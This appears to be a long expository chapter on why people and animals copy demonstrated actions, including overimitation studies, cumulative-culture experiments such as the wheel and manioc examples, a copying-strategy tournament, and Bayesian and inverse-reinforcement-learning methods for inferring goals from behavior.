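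If children copy useless steps because they have learned a norm, they should expect other people to follow it too, and regard leaving out a step as a mistake (Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy, 2018). Children do criticize a puppet for leaving out useless steps. This is hard to explain by affiliation, because correcting a puppet does not make the child more like the demonstrator. A child who thought the step was mechanically necessary might also correct the puppet, but should do so in any setting. Yet in an experiment by Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2015), children criticized the puppet less often when it acted in a different context from the original demonstration, as one would expect if the rule belonged to a particular game. This is probably the best evidence for any of the four explanations, although it shows what children expect of others more directly than why they copy.

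Affiliation cannot fully explain the copying, since Horner and Whiten's children copied when they were alone. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, found that zoo visitors, both children and adults, copied useless steps even though they did not know they were in an experiment and had no interaction with the demonstrator. But the demonstrator's character sometimes matters. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that children copied a kind demonstrator and an unkind one equally, but came to prefer the kind one's method once they knew the task had more than one solution. They seem to have copied by default and let their feelings about the demonstrator influence them only when they had a choice.

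The best evidence for affiliation comes from dogs. According to *Watched or not*, a study of dogs that also reviews earlier work, dogs copy useless actions more from their caregiver than from a stranger, and often do so after they have already got the food. Mackie and Huber (2024), in *Dogs with prior experience of a task still overimitate their caregiver*, tested 81 dogs. Some had already learned for themselves that stepping on a box did not help them get a ball out of a bucket, but they still copied their caregiver's step onto the box. So although children and apes differ, copying useless steps is not unique to humans, and an animal can do it without being confused about what the steps do.

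The idea that children copy everything by default when they are uncertain is often called "copy all, refine later". A child who meets many unfamiliar objects saves effort by copying the whole routine and dropping unnecessary steps with experience. This predicts that copying should respond to evidence. Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues found this in *Children’s Imitation of Causal Action Sequences* when they varied the statistical evidence about which steps mattered and whether the demonstrator was teaching. The idea also predicts more copying with an opaque box than with a clear one. *The interaction of social and perceivable causal factors in shaping ‘over-imitation’* found this difference in children aged six and seven but not in those aged four and five. The children in Horner and Whiten's study were younger still and didn't show it either. Young children may therefore apply the rule crudely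 at first and become more selective later. But the rule doesn't explain why children in Lyons, Young and Keil's study ignored a direct instruction to do only what was necessary.

These explanations are compatible, and different children, or the same child with different objects, may copy for different reasons. In most of these experiments, copying the unnecessary step delayed getting the sticker or the turtle by only a few seconds. When $c$ is that small, even a slight belief that the step matters, or a slight wish to do things properly, is enough to make a child copy it.

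### Adults and other cultures

McGuigan, Gladstone and Cook (2012), in *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, summarize earlier experiments in which adults copied useless tool actions more faithfully than preschool children. Adults understand clear boxes at least as well as preschoolers do, so this suggests that overimitation isn't just a childish error. *Investigating the Mechanisms of Cultural Acquisition* found that adults kept copying under time pressure with money at stake. Fewer than half did so when they thought the demonstrator was just another participant, which suggests that adults copy partly because they assume the demonstrator knows something they don't.

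Nielsen and Tomaselli (2010), in *Overimitation in Kalahari Bushman children and the origins of human cultural cognition*, found similar copying of useless steps among children in remote Bushman communities in southern Africa and children in a large industrialized city. But Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, point out that all the non-Western groups in earlier studies had a history of close contact with Western culture. They tested people in the Congo Basin who had much less. *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* summarizes their results: Aka hunter-gatherer children copied useless steps far less than Aka adults or the children of their farming neighbors, the Ngandu. All people may therefore be able to overimitate, but children may start earlier in some societies than in others.

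Comparisons like these depend heavily on how researchers run and score the task. Hoehl and colleagues note that children in a laboratory may copy to show that they were paying attention, and that a playful session gives them no reason to be efficient. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation*, add that many studies record only whether a child performed the useless step, so a child who taps the box once gets the same score as one who taps it three times exactly as demonstrated. Recent studies have also replaced the unfamiliar adult with parents, teachers, puppets and robots. Some found that children copied familiar people more, and others found the reverse. Hu and Li (2025), whom Marin and colleagues cite, found that five- and six-year-olds kept copying useless steps even after a robot had shown them an efficient way.

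Marin and colleagues object that nearly all the tasks end in a visible result, such as a sticker or a toy. Many routines that children learn at home, such as prayers or preparing offerings for the dead, have no visible result by which to judge whether a step was necessary, so someone who left out every step without a visible effect would leave out the whole routine.

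## A wheel that improves although its builders do not understand it

Children who copy a useless step on a puzzle box lose only a few seconds, but skipping a step that only looks useless can do far more harm. According to the *cultural niche hypothesis*, much of human technology involves steps of this second kind. It holds that bows and kayaks improved over generations because people kept whatever changes happened to work, without needing to know why. In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published a test of the idea with French university students and a wheel in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

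The wheel rolled down a sloping track one meter long. It had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit at any of 12 positions, which allows 12⁴ = 20,736 arrangements. Students worked alone, in 14 chains of five, and each had five tries at making the wheel faster. Everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Students earned more if the next person also did well, so they had a reason to finish on good arrangements.

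The instructions stated the goal, so nobody had to infer it, but knowing how to reach it was hard. Weights close to the axle make the wheel easier to spin, while weights further out at the top and on the downhill side start it moving sooner, so the best wheel is a compromise between the two.

On their last try, the first students in the chains averaged 123.6 meters per hour, or about 29 seconds for the track. The fifth students averaged 145.7, or about 25 seconds, which is about 70 percent of the way from the first students' speed to the fastest possible speed. Afterwards, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. The first students got 4.6 right on average and the fifth students got 4.5. Guessing at random among the three possible answers would give an average of 3.3.

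The fifth students therefore built better wheels without being any better at predicting how wheels behave. However, students mostly tried wheels that were balanced or leaned the right way, and Derex and colleagues accept that such hunches sped up the improvement.

### Passing on a theory

In another 14 chains, students also wrote down a short theory of what made the wheel fast, and the next student read it. The wheels in these chains improved no faster. Students' understanding barely rose from the start of a chain to its end, although the last students did slightly better on the test than the last students in the chains without theories.

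Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 read only that the weights should be close to the axle, 17 read only that the top and downhill weights should be further out, and just 6 read both. The other 18 inherited irrelevant theories. Students who read only about keeping the weights close mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better than students without a theory on questions about that principle, and worse on questions about tipping the wheel forward. Students who read only about the top and downhill weights built lopsided wheels and showed the opposite pattern on the questions.

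A partial theory seems to have had this effect by narrowing what people tried. Some students who had inherited no theory also happened to build only balanced wheels, and they too understood balance less well than spin. The wheel depends on only two principles, so better understanding of one made up for worse understanding of the other. Derex and colleagues point out that a bow depends on many more, so a theory about one of them could leave its user ignorant of all the rest.

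Adding an explanation to a good example did not help. Students received each arrangement with its measured speed, so they could see whether it was worth keeping. Nobody had tested the explanations that way, so students could pass a useless one down the chain as easily as a good one.

### Did the builders understand it after all?

Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*. They think people improve technology largely through *technical reasoning*, the ability to reason about how physical objects work. In their account of the study, *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, they explain that they suspected a flaw in the original test. One of the three answers, "no difference", was always wrong, but students who expected each answer to be right equally often would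 have picked it about a third of the time.

The team built a copy of the wheel in Lyon and wrote two new tests of 24 questions that did not include that answer. They also tested a control group that never worked with the wheel. This time, understanding and speed both rose along the chains.

The flaw probably does not explain the original result by itself. A tempting wrong answer should lower scores at every position in the chain, and it would make any rise in scores smaller without eliminating it. But the original test had only ten questions, and its margin of error was wide enough to include a gain of about one correct answer between the first student and the fifth.

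In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran the wheel experiment a third time, with 90 people in Gothenburg. They too removed the "no difference" answer. Wheel speeds rose again and test scores rose slightly, but people who built faster wheels did no better on the test. However, participants' written theories improved over the first four positions in the chain, and better theories went with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test measured the wrong skill, since people had practiced building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them.

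That is a fair criticism of the flat scores in Lille. The Gothenburg theories may not show understanding either, because everyone after the first person in a chain inherited one and could pass on a good sentence without understanding it. Speed and theory quality also both rose along the chains, so they would tend to correlate even if neither helped the other.

The claim that understanding stays flat while technology improves therefore looks doubtful. People can still start from a design better than any they would have worked out alone, and improve it without a full or correct theory. The Lyon result is compatible with this, because people may have come to understand the wheel better *because* they inherited good ones. An experiment could separate the effect of inheriting good wheels from the effect of understanding them by showing some students only the speeds and never the rolling wheel,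 which would make it harder for them to learn why a design worked.

Derex and Boyd, in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, grant that people reason in complex ways, but object that Osiurak's side neglects the time and energy it would take to acquire skills without learning from others. Boyd told Scientific American about an earlier computer experiment in which people built virtual totem poles with tools they first had to make. People who could learn from others had an advantage, which grew as the task became more complicated. This shows that social learning matters, but it doesn't rule out that the learners also reasoned.

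### Poison that the cook cannot taste

The best-known real example is manioc, also called cassava, a root that many people in the tropics live on. Some varieties contain enough cyanide to poison anyone who eats them unprocessed. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon spend about a quarter of their day making manioc safe to eat. The anthropologist Darna Dufour and her colleagues measured the cyanide at each stage of this process and found that it fell at every one.

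Joseph Henrich built an argument on this work in his book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Boiling manioc removes its bitterness and most of its cyanide, so a cook who stopped there would have food that tasted fine and made nobody ill right away. The remaining cyanide could still cause goiter or nerve damage over the years, and letting the manioc rest for a few days removes it. A cook who skipped this step would be unlikely to discover its purpose, because the harm comes too late to connect with the food. She wouldn't see other people suffer from it either, because everyone follows the recipe. Henrich calls such steps *causally opaque* and argues that natural selection favored people who trusted inherited practice over their own judgment.

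Steps can also hide each other's effects. Fogarty and Hoyle (2026), in *The evolutionary accessibility of cultural fitness landscapes*, put together rough figures for four common steps. Peeling removes half of the cyanide, a day's soaking removes 31 percent of what is left, and boiling removes 45 percent of what is left after that. The share remaining is

$$0.5 \times 0.69 \times 0.55 \approx 0.19.$$

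Grating removes nothing by itself, but it breaks open the plant's cells, which helps the soaking. Fogarty and Hoyle assume, for illustration, that grating raises the effect of soaking from 31 to 41 percent, which would lower the remaining share to 16 percent. Someone who tried grating alone would find that it removed nothing and might wrongly leave it out.

Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, dispute that the Tukanoans are taking anything on faith. The laborious early steps have obvious benefits, since they remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness. The remaining step, resting, takes time but no effort. When Mercier and Morin asked Dufour whether resting changed the taste, she replied that it gives the bread a sourdough flavor and a better texture, and that people often commented on how well a woman made her bread.

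This weakens the example considerably, because a cook who wants good bread has an ordinary reason to wait. Mercier and Morin concede that the Tukanoans may like sour bread because they grew up with it, in which case copying could have come first and the taste for sour bread later. They suggest giving both kinds of bread to people from other cultures to see which they prefer.

But even if taste explains everything, the cook doesn't know that she is removing a slow poison. Taste is then confounded with safety, because every batch made the traditional way both tastes good and is safe. An observer who correctly inferred that the cook wanted sour bread might get the flavor faster by adding something sour, but leave the cyanide in.

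### Why copying won a tournament

None of this explains how a learner can do well by copying people who may not know what they are doing either. Rendell and colleagues looked for an answer in *Why Copy Others?* (2010). They offered €10,000 for the best learning strategy in a simulated world and received 104 entries.

The world offered 100 behaviors, a few of which paid well and most of which paid poorly. The payoffs changed from time to time. In each round, a simulated agent could do one of three things:

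- *Innovate*, which taught it a new behavior at random and exactly what that behavior paid.
- *Observe*, which showed it a behavior that another agent was performing, with some risk of error about both the behavior and the payoff.
- *Exploit*, which meant performing a behavior it already knew, and was the only way to earn anything.

Agents that earned more left more offspring, which inherited their strategy. The winning entry, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by observing. When the organizers altered it to learn only by innovating, it came last among the finalists. This surprised them, because observing took a turn, just as innovating did, and was less reliable. In the first stage of the tournament, agents learned no new behavior from 53 percent of their observations, mostly because they already knew the one they saw.

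Observing won because agents performed the best behavior they knew. A copier never saw the poor ones that the demonstrator had tried and dropped. The size of this advantage is easy to work out for the kind of payoffs in the tournament, which followed an exponential distribution. If the average behavior pays $\mu$, and a demonstrator performs the best of $k$ behaviors that it learned at random, a copier can expect

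$$\mu\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{k}\right).$$

Innovating gives an average payoff of $\mu$. Copying someone who knows two behaviors gives $1.5\mu$, and copying someone who knows five gives about $2.3\mu$. The copier doesn't have to know why the behavior works, or even how well. Rendell and colleagues found that copying still did well when observation gave no useful information about payoffs.

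However, the tournament compared copying with trial and error, not with goal inference. No agent could infer another's goal or work out from one behavior why a different one might work better. The result shows that a demonstrator's choices contain useful information, which a good reasoner could also use.

Copiers also depended on others to discover new behaviors. The entries that did best in competition tended to earn least when they made up the whole population. A population of pure copiers got new behaviors only through copying mistakes, and it could not keep its earnings high when the organizers removed those mistakes.

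*The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024) reports a later tournament in which agents could spend time improving a behavior and others could copy the improved version. Strategies that improved behaviors selectively did best while there was still much to improve, but simple copiers thrived once behaviors were highly refined. If human technology works the same way, people should copy most readily where their predecessors have already made most of the improvements.

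### When copying stops paying

Copying works better than working things out only when the causes are hidden, the demonstrators have dropped methods that failed, and the world has not changed much since.

When the causes are visible, a learner can safely leave out useless steps, as the chimpanzees did with the clear puzzle box. Sometimes a learner can even tell how an object was made by looking at it. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, a study in which people made baskets, suggests that someone who found a simple discarded tool beside the remains of a meal could work out both its purpose and its construction. This is much less plausible for something like a bow, whose construction is not evident from the finished object.

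In Rendell's tournament, copying did poorly in simulations where the organizers stopped copiers from benefiting from the demonstrators' choices. Demonstrators also select only for what matters to them. Any given behavior was equally useful to everyone in the tournament, but cooks who choose recipes by flavor will drop the bitter ones, and will drop those that poison people slowly only if they also taste bitter.

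Change turned out to matter less in the tournament than one might expect. An innovate-only version of the winner gained a foothold only when each payoff had a 50 percent chance of changing every round. One reason is that the winner trusted old information less. If it had learned $i$ rounds ago that a behavior paid $w$, it estimated the present payoff as

$$w(1-p)^i + \bar{w}\big(1-(1-p)^i\big),$$

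where $p$ is the estimated chance of a change in any round and $\bar{w}$ is the average payoff of all behaviors. Suppose a behavior paid 10 when the agent saw it 20 rounds ago, and the average is 2. With a 1 percent chance of change per round, the estimate is still about 8.5. With a 5 percent chance, it drops to about 4.9, and the agent has more reason to look again.

People who follow a tradition often cannot tell how old its information is or what change would make it wrong. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that a learner who doesn't know why a technique works may keep succeeding until the materials or surroundings change, and then not know what to adjust.

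People also abandon a useful step more easily when they don't know the reason for it. A reader of Mercier and Morin's essay replied with a passage by the physician Hans Rosling, who investigated an outbreak of paralysis in Mozambique in 1981. People there knew they had to process cassava for three days, but nobody had heard of anyone being poisoned by it. After a terrible harvest, the government was paying record prices for processed cassava, so farmers sold all they had and came home so hungry that they ate the roots raw. Mercier answered that this looked like acute poisoning, which people can learn about from experience, whereas Henrich's argument concerns slow poisoning. But these farmers had no such experience, because the three-day rule had prevented the poisonings they could have learned from.

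## People who read goals from mazes and slot machines

If someone watches a Tukanoan cook leave her manioc to rest and concludes that she wants sour bread, they have inferred one goal from behavior that would fit several. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) wrote a formula for such inferences in *Action understanding as inverse planning* and compared it with the judgments of adults who watched a small circle move through a maze.

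A planner starts from a goal and works out what to do. In inverse planning, an observer starts from what the demonstrator did and asks how likely a planner with each possible goal would be to do the same. Bayes' rule combines the answer with how likely each goal was beforehand:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal})\, P(\text{goal}).$$

To use the rule, the observer needs a model of how a planner acts. Baker and colleagues assume that every move costs something until the planner reaches its goal. For a given goal, let $Q(s,a)$ be minus the total cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the best route from there. The planner takes each action with probability

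$$P(a \mid s, \text{goal}) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big).$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the planner picks the best action. At $\beta = 0$ it moves at random, and at a very high $\beta$ it almost never makes a mistake.

Suppose a demonstrator stands in a corridor with goal A at the left end and goal B at the right end, and the observer thinks the two equally likely. A step left brings the demonstrator one unit nearer A and one unit further from B. If the goal is A, a step left therefore leaves a route two units shorter than a step right does. With $\beta = 1$,

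$$P(\text{left} \mid A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} \approx 0.88, \qquad P(\text{left} \mid B) \approx 0.12.$$

One step left raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.88. A second step left raises it to

$$\frac{0.88^2}{0.88^2 + 0.12^2} \approx 0.98.$$

If the demonstrator now steps through a door that shortens the way to both goals equally, the observer's probability stays at 0.98.

### Circles in a maze

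In the first experiment, 16 people watched an animation of a circle moving through a grid of 17 by 9 squares with three marked places, A, B and C. The researchers told them that the circle was an intelligent alien heading for one of these places and that it could not pass through walls. The animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each place was to be the alien's goal.

Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with four models of what an observer might assume:

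- *Fixed goal*: the circle wants to reach one place, and any deviation from the shortest route is a mistake.
- *Changing goal*: the circle may switch to another goal after any move.
- *Subgoal*: the circle may want to visit some other square on the way to its final goal.
- *Last move*: the goal is probably whatever the circle has just moved towards, and earlier moves don't matter.

These can diverge widely in the corridor. Suppose the demonstrator takes three steps left and then one step right. An observer who assumes a fixed goal still gives A a probability of 98 percent, because the step right cancels only one of the steps left. A second observer assumes that after each step, there is a one-in-four chance that the demonstrator chooses again at random between the two goals. That observer gives A 45 percent. An observer who considers only the last move gives it 12 percent.

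In the second experiment, 16 people saw the whole route first and then judged which goal the circle had at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched a circle take one or more routes to a single marked goal, and then predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

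| Model | Judging the present goal | Judging an earlier goal | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last-move model did nearly as well as the best model in the first experiment because all four models gave similar answers for most of the displays. It made its large errors on displays where a wall with a gap in the middle stood between the circle and the goals. A was in the upper right corner and B in the lower right. In some of these displays, the circle went over the top of the wall instead of through the gap. Its next moves were about equally good for reaching A or B, but people rated A nearly twice as likely as B. A circle heading for B would have gone through the gap. When the wall had no gap and the circle took the same route, people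 were undecided between the two. They evidently considered what else the circle could have done, as Gergely and colleagues thought infants did with the lamp.

In the third experiment, some of the routes made a detour through an empty square. Under Bayes' rule, a goal with an extra stop starts out less probable, so although it could explain any detour, it is worth considering only if it makes the observed route much more likely. People's answers followed the same pattern. They inferred a stop when the circle detoured through the same square from different starting points, but not when it detoured to get around a wall or when the routes had no turning point in common. When they did infer a stop, they became more confident with each new route.

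No model fit people's answers best in all three experiments. In each experiment, though, the model that fit best also assigned the highest probability to the routes people were shown. Baker and colleagues suggest that people infer the kind of goal as well as the specific goal.

These fits are very good, but the researchers chose $\beta$ and the other settings separately for each experiment to match participants' answers. The problem was also easier than usual because participants could see the whole maze and knew that the circle had a goal. Because the researchers drew the routes themselves, the results show that people agree with the formula, but not how often people or the formula would be right about a real demonstrator.

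### When the demonstrator plans badly

An observer who applies Bayes' rule correctly can still infer the wrong goal if their model of the demonstrator is wrong. The mildest mistake is to misjudge $\beta$. Suppose the demonstrator in the corridor wants A but is careless, with a true $\beta$ of 0.25, and steps the wrong way 38 percent of the time. An observer who assumes $\beta = 2$ will be 98 percent sure of B if the first step is to the right. More steps will correct this, since most of them will be to the left.

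Observing more actions does not correct for a systematic mistake. Suppose a woman prefers a hot meal to a biscuit but never thinks more than three steps ahead. The biscuits are two steps away and the meal is six, so she eats a biscuit every evening. An observer assumes that she plans perfectly apart from some noise, and that someone who preferred biscuits would take one on 88 percent of evenings, compared with 12 percent for someone who preferred the meal. After five evenings, the observer's odds that she prefers biscuits are about 22,000 to 1.

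A habit can mislead an observer even when it doesn't make the demonstrator's route longer. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of a man whose office is southeast of his home and whose grocery store is northeast of it. He can reach the store equally fast by going north first or east first, but he prefers to go north first, through a park. One day he sets off east. An observer who knows only the distances learns nothing about his destination, because east is on a shortest route to both places. But suppose he starts east on half of his trips to the office and only a tenth of his trips to the store. If the two destinations were equally likely beforehand, an observer who knows his habits can be 83 percent sure that he is going to work.

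### Any goal fits some planner

Inferring the demonstrator's way of planning along with the goal would be safer, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot determine both from behavior alone.

They use the word *planner* for whatever turns a person's reward function into behavior, including all the person's biases. If $p$ is the planner, $R$ the reward function and $\pi$ the person's policy, then

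$$p(R) = \pi.$$

They assume that the observer already knows $\pi$, and so can predict what the person would do in every state. Even then, the observer cannot work out $R$, because for any reward function, some planner produces this same policy, such as one that ignores the reward and does what the person does. Whatever the observer then does to help, some reward function that fits the evidence makes the result at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

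Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. By this measure, some absurd explanations do extremely well:

- The demonstrator wants nothing and just follows the policy.
- The demonstrator wants, at every moment, to do exactly what it is doing.
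- The demonstrator wants, at every moment, to avoid doing exactly what it is doing, and always picks the action it likes least.

Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy. Each of these absurd explanations is just the policy plus a line or two of code, so it is about as short as an explanation can be.

A realistic explanation would probably be longer because it would have to include how strong each of the person's biases was in each situation. In experiments, irrelevant numbers shift what people will pay, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that judgments about what counts as a bias also vary between cultures, and even in the same person from one occasion to the next, so one cannot work them out from the policy. They offer this part as a conjecture, since nobody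 has a formal definition of a realistic explanation.

They also show that simplicity cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite. If you reverse the reward function in any explanation and replace the planner with one that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the behavior stays the same and the program grows by little more than two minus signs. A demonstrator who carries a cup to the sink might want it there, or might want to keep it out of the sink but choose the wrong action at every step.

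The first absurd explanation on the list corresponds to behavioral cloning, which stores a policy but no goal. The second says that the goal was to perform the demonstrated actions. A learner guided only by simplicity could therefore infer a goal and still end up copying the demonstrated path.

Demonstrations in other kitchens would correct the window learner but would not expose a reversed planner, which is reversed in every kitchen. The observer needs some assumption that does not come from the behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and conclude that people must share some of them, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. The instructions for Baker's participants included one, that the circle was moving towards a goal.

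The theorem doesn't establish how much an observer has to assume. It shows that goals can't be inferred from behavior and a preference for simple explanations alone, but someone's statements about what they want, or a rough idea of how competent they are, could rule out many of the absurd explanations.

### Telling the learner more about the demonstrator

One approach is to give the learner a short list of weaknesses the demonstrator may have. Armstrong and Mindermann cite 2015 work by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, who used Bayesian methods to infer people's preferences together with specific biases, including planning only a short way ahead. Such an observer could understand the woman with the biscuits after seeing one more evening, with the meal moved to within two steps of her. If she takes the meal, a preference for meals combined with short foresight explains both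 choices, while a preference for biscuits explains only the first. This works because the list contains only a few possible weaknesses, and a demonstrator whose weakness is not on it will still mislead the observer.

Elhadad and colleagues let the learner pick up the demonstrator's habits from examples. Their method, GRAIL, trains a separate policy on demonstrations of each possible goal. To recognize the goal of a new demonstration, it checks which policy best predicts the actions seen so far. The policies can be trained by behavioral cloning, so cloning becomes a tool for inferring goals. They can also be trained by adversarial imitation, which adjusts a policy until a second network can't easily distinguish its behavior from the demonstrator's.

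The researchers compared GRAIL with a recognizer that learns by trial and error how to reach each goal efficiently, then assumes that the demonstrator also moves efficiently. Both had to identify a simulated walker's goal in a 9-by-9 grid from the first part of its route. The researchers used $F_1$ scores, which combine how many cases of each goal a method finds with how often it is right when it names that goal. A perfect score is 1.

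| Demonstrator | Possible goals | Share of route seen | Efficiency-based recognizer | GRAIL, cloned policies | GRAIL, adversarial policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes its favorite shortest route | 2 | 20–40% | 0.3–0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Makes needless turns | 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Makes needless turns | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Takes a shortest route without mistakes | 2 | 30% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
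| Takes a shortest route without mistakes | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

GRAIL had its biggest advantage when the demonstrator had a favorite route. But this test was easy, because the demonstrator always started north for one goal and east for the other. An inverse planner like Baker's would also have recognized the routes that started north, since north led away from the other goal. It would have had to guess only when the route started east, so it should have been right about three times in four. The efficiency-based recognizer's low score therefore probably reflects problems with that program as well as its assumption about the demonstrator. When the demonstrator made needless turns and there were six possible goals, cloned policies still did much better than the recognizer on average, although results varied a lot between runs.

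GRAIL avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem because somebody has already sorted the training demonstrations by goal. It can identify which goal on its list a demonstrator is pursuing, but it cannot discover goals that are not on it. The researchers also did not test it in surroundings that differed from those in training, and a policy trained on the man's walks through the park would not necessarily predict his route if the park closed.

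Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask for a different piece of information, which is an upper limit on how badly each demonstrator performs. For a candidate reward function $r$, let $V_r^*$ be the reward that the best possible behavior would collect, and $V_r^k$ the reward that demonstrator $k$ collects. The learner keeps every reward function for which

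$$V_r^* - V_r^k \le \varepsilon_k \quad \text{for every demonstrator } k,$$

where $\varepsilon_k$ is the stated limit. Each new demonstrator adds a condition, so the set of surviving reward functions can shrink but never grow. The limits also rule out reversed planners, unless they are set very loosely, because a demonstrator who did the wrong thing at every step would fall far short of the best behavior.

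Kim and colleagues prove that the learner can recover suitable reward functions even if no demonstrator comes close to the best behavior, provided that the demonstrators' combined strengths cover enough of the task. They tested this in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that let a walker jump to another square. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The researchers measured how far the truly best policy fell short of the highest possible score under the inferred reward function, where 0 means that no policy scores higher. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With a standard method that looks for the reward function under which the demonstrations are most likely, it dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550.

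The standard method did badly because it gives high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often. For any given portal, 19 of the 20 demonstrators ignored it, so the method was unlikely to give a high reward for using it. The same thing happened when the researchers trained a small language model on arithmetic problems. Five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five calculation tools and made errors with the other four. After learning from all five, the new method scored a correct answer above a nearly correct one 75 percent of the time. The standard method averaged 32 percent, which is worse than guessing.

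Somebody still has to supply the limits, and limits that are too strict may exclude the true reward function. If nobody knows them, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the results. A reward function that gives every action the same score also satisfies all the conditions, so the learner looks for one that scores the demonstrators as far as possible above some policy known to be worse. All three approaches avoid the absurd explanations by adding information that behavior does not contain, as Armstrong and Mindermann said would be necessary.

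### Copying a gambler or working out what they want

Baker's participants had to name a goal or predict a route, so they could not simply copy. In everyday life, people can avoid the difficulty of inferring a goal by doing what the demonstrator did. Gonzalez and Chang, in *Arbitrating Computational Models of Observational Learning*, give the example of a traveler who cannot read a menu. The traveler can order whatever the person in front ordered and will probably get a meal, but may not like it.

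Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty (2019), in *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning*, designed a gambling task in which people could use either strategy. Three slot machines paid out green, blue or red tokens. Only one color was worth money at any time, and the valuable color changed without warning. Colors on each machine showed the chance of getting each kind of token. On two thirds of the trials, participants watched another player who knew which color was valuable. On the rest, they played for themselves.

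Participants saw the color of the token the other player won but not whether it was worth anything, so they could not simply learn which machine had paid well.

One machine was always out of order, and the researchers varied which one, to separate the two strategies. Suppose the machines have these chances of paying out each color:

| Machine | Green | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 75% | 20% | 5% |
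| Middle | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| Right | 20% | 5% | 75% |

The right machine is out of order, and the player chooses the left one over the middle one. Only someone who wanted green tokens would do that. On the next two trials the left machine is out of order, and the player chooses the right one over the middle one, which again fits wanting green. The observer then chooses between left and right. An imitator picks the right machine because the player used it most often, while an emulator picks the left one because it is the best source of green tokens.

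The researchers tested 30 people, and then another 30 after publicly registering their methods and the results of the first study. In both groups, the player's past actions and the color that an observer could infer from them each helped predict participants' choices. In the first group, the model that best predicted the choices of people it had not been fitted to mixed imitation and emulation, giving emulation more weight when emulation's predictions were more reliable. It predicted 76.5 percent of choices, compared with 67.8 percent for a simple model that only emulated. Simulated players who only imitated reproduced only the effect of past actions, and those who only emulated reproduced only the effect of the inferred color.

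The conditions changed between blocks of 30 trials. In some blocks the machines had clearly different odds, as in the table above. In others each machine paid out its three colors 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time, which made the player's goal harder to infer. The valuable color changed once in stable blocks and five times in volatile ones. Gonzalez and Chang report that people emulated more when the machines had clearly different odds. They also imitated slightly more in stable blocks than in volatile ones, where the player's past actions soon went out of date.

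The player always chose the best available machine, so a perfect reasoner would learn as much about the goal when the odds were close as when they were further apart, as long as the machines ranked in the same order for each color. People may have found close odds harder to compare, or allowed for mistakes by the player. Getting the goal right also mattered less, because the best machine gave the valuable token only half the time and the worst gave it a fifth of the time. Any of these would make copying more attractive, and the experiment did not separate them.

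Participants did the task in a brain scanner. In both groups, activity in several brain areas rose and fell with the reliability of emulation. Gonzalez and Chang note that a similar link for imitation appeared in the first group but not in the second. They also question whether the model would work outside this task, since real demonstrators respond to the people watching them.

In *Exploring How Information Shapes Human Inference from Demonstrations*, Ibs, Schäfer and Rothkopf (2024) found much less copying. Their 17 participants steered a robot across a small grid on a foreign planet. The robot used different amounts of fuel on different kinds of terrain, and participants had to work out these amounts from five demonstrations of the most fuel-efficient routes. They then steered the robot through the same grid and through another with the terrain rearranged.

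The researchers compared participants' routes with two models. One used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the penalty for each kind of terrain and the target's location. The other imitated what the demonstrator had done in squares with similar surroundings. In the rearranged grid, inverse reinforcement learning explained 205 of the 224 routes better than imitation did. Participants also made fewer poor moves than the imitation model. By contrast, an earlier study by Isaac Lage and colleagues, using similar tasks, found that in some cases people relied on what the demonstrator had done in similar situations.

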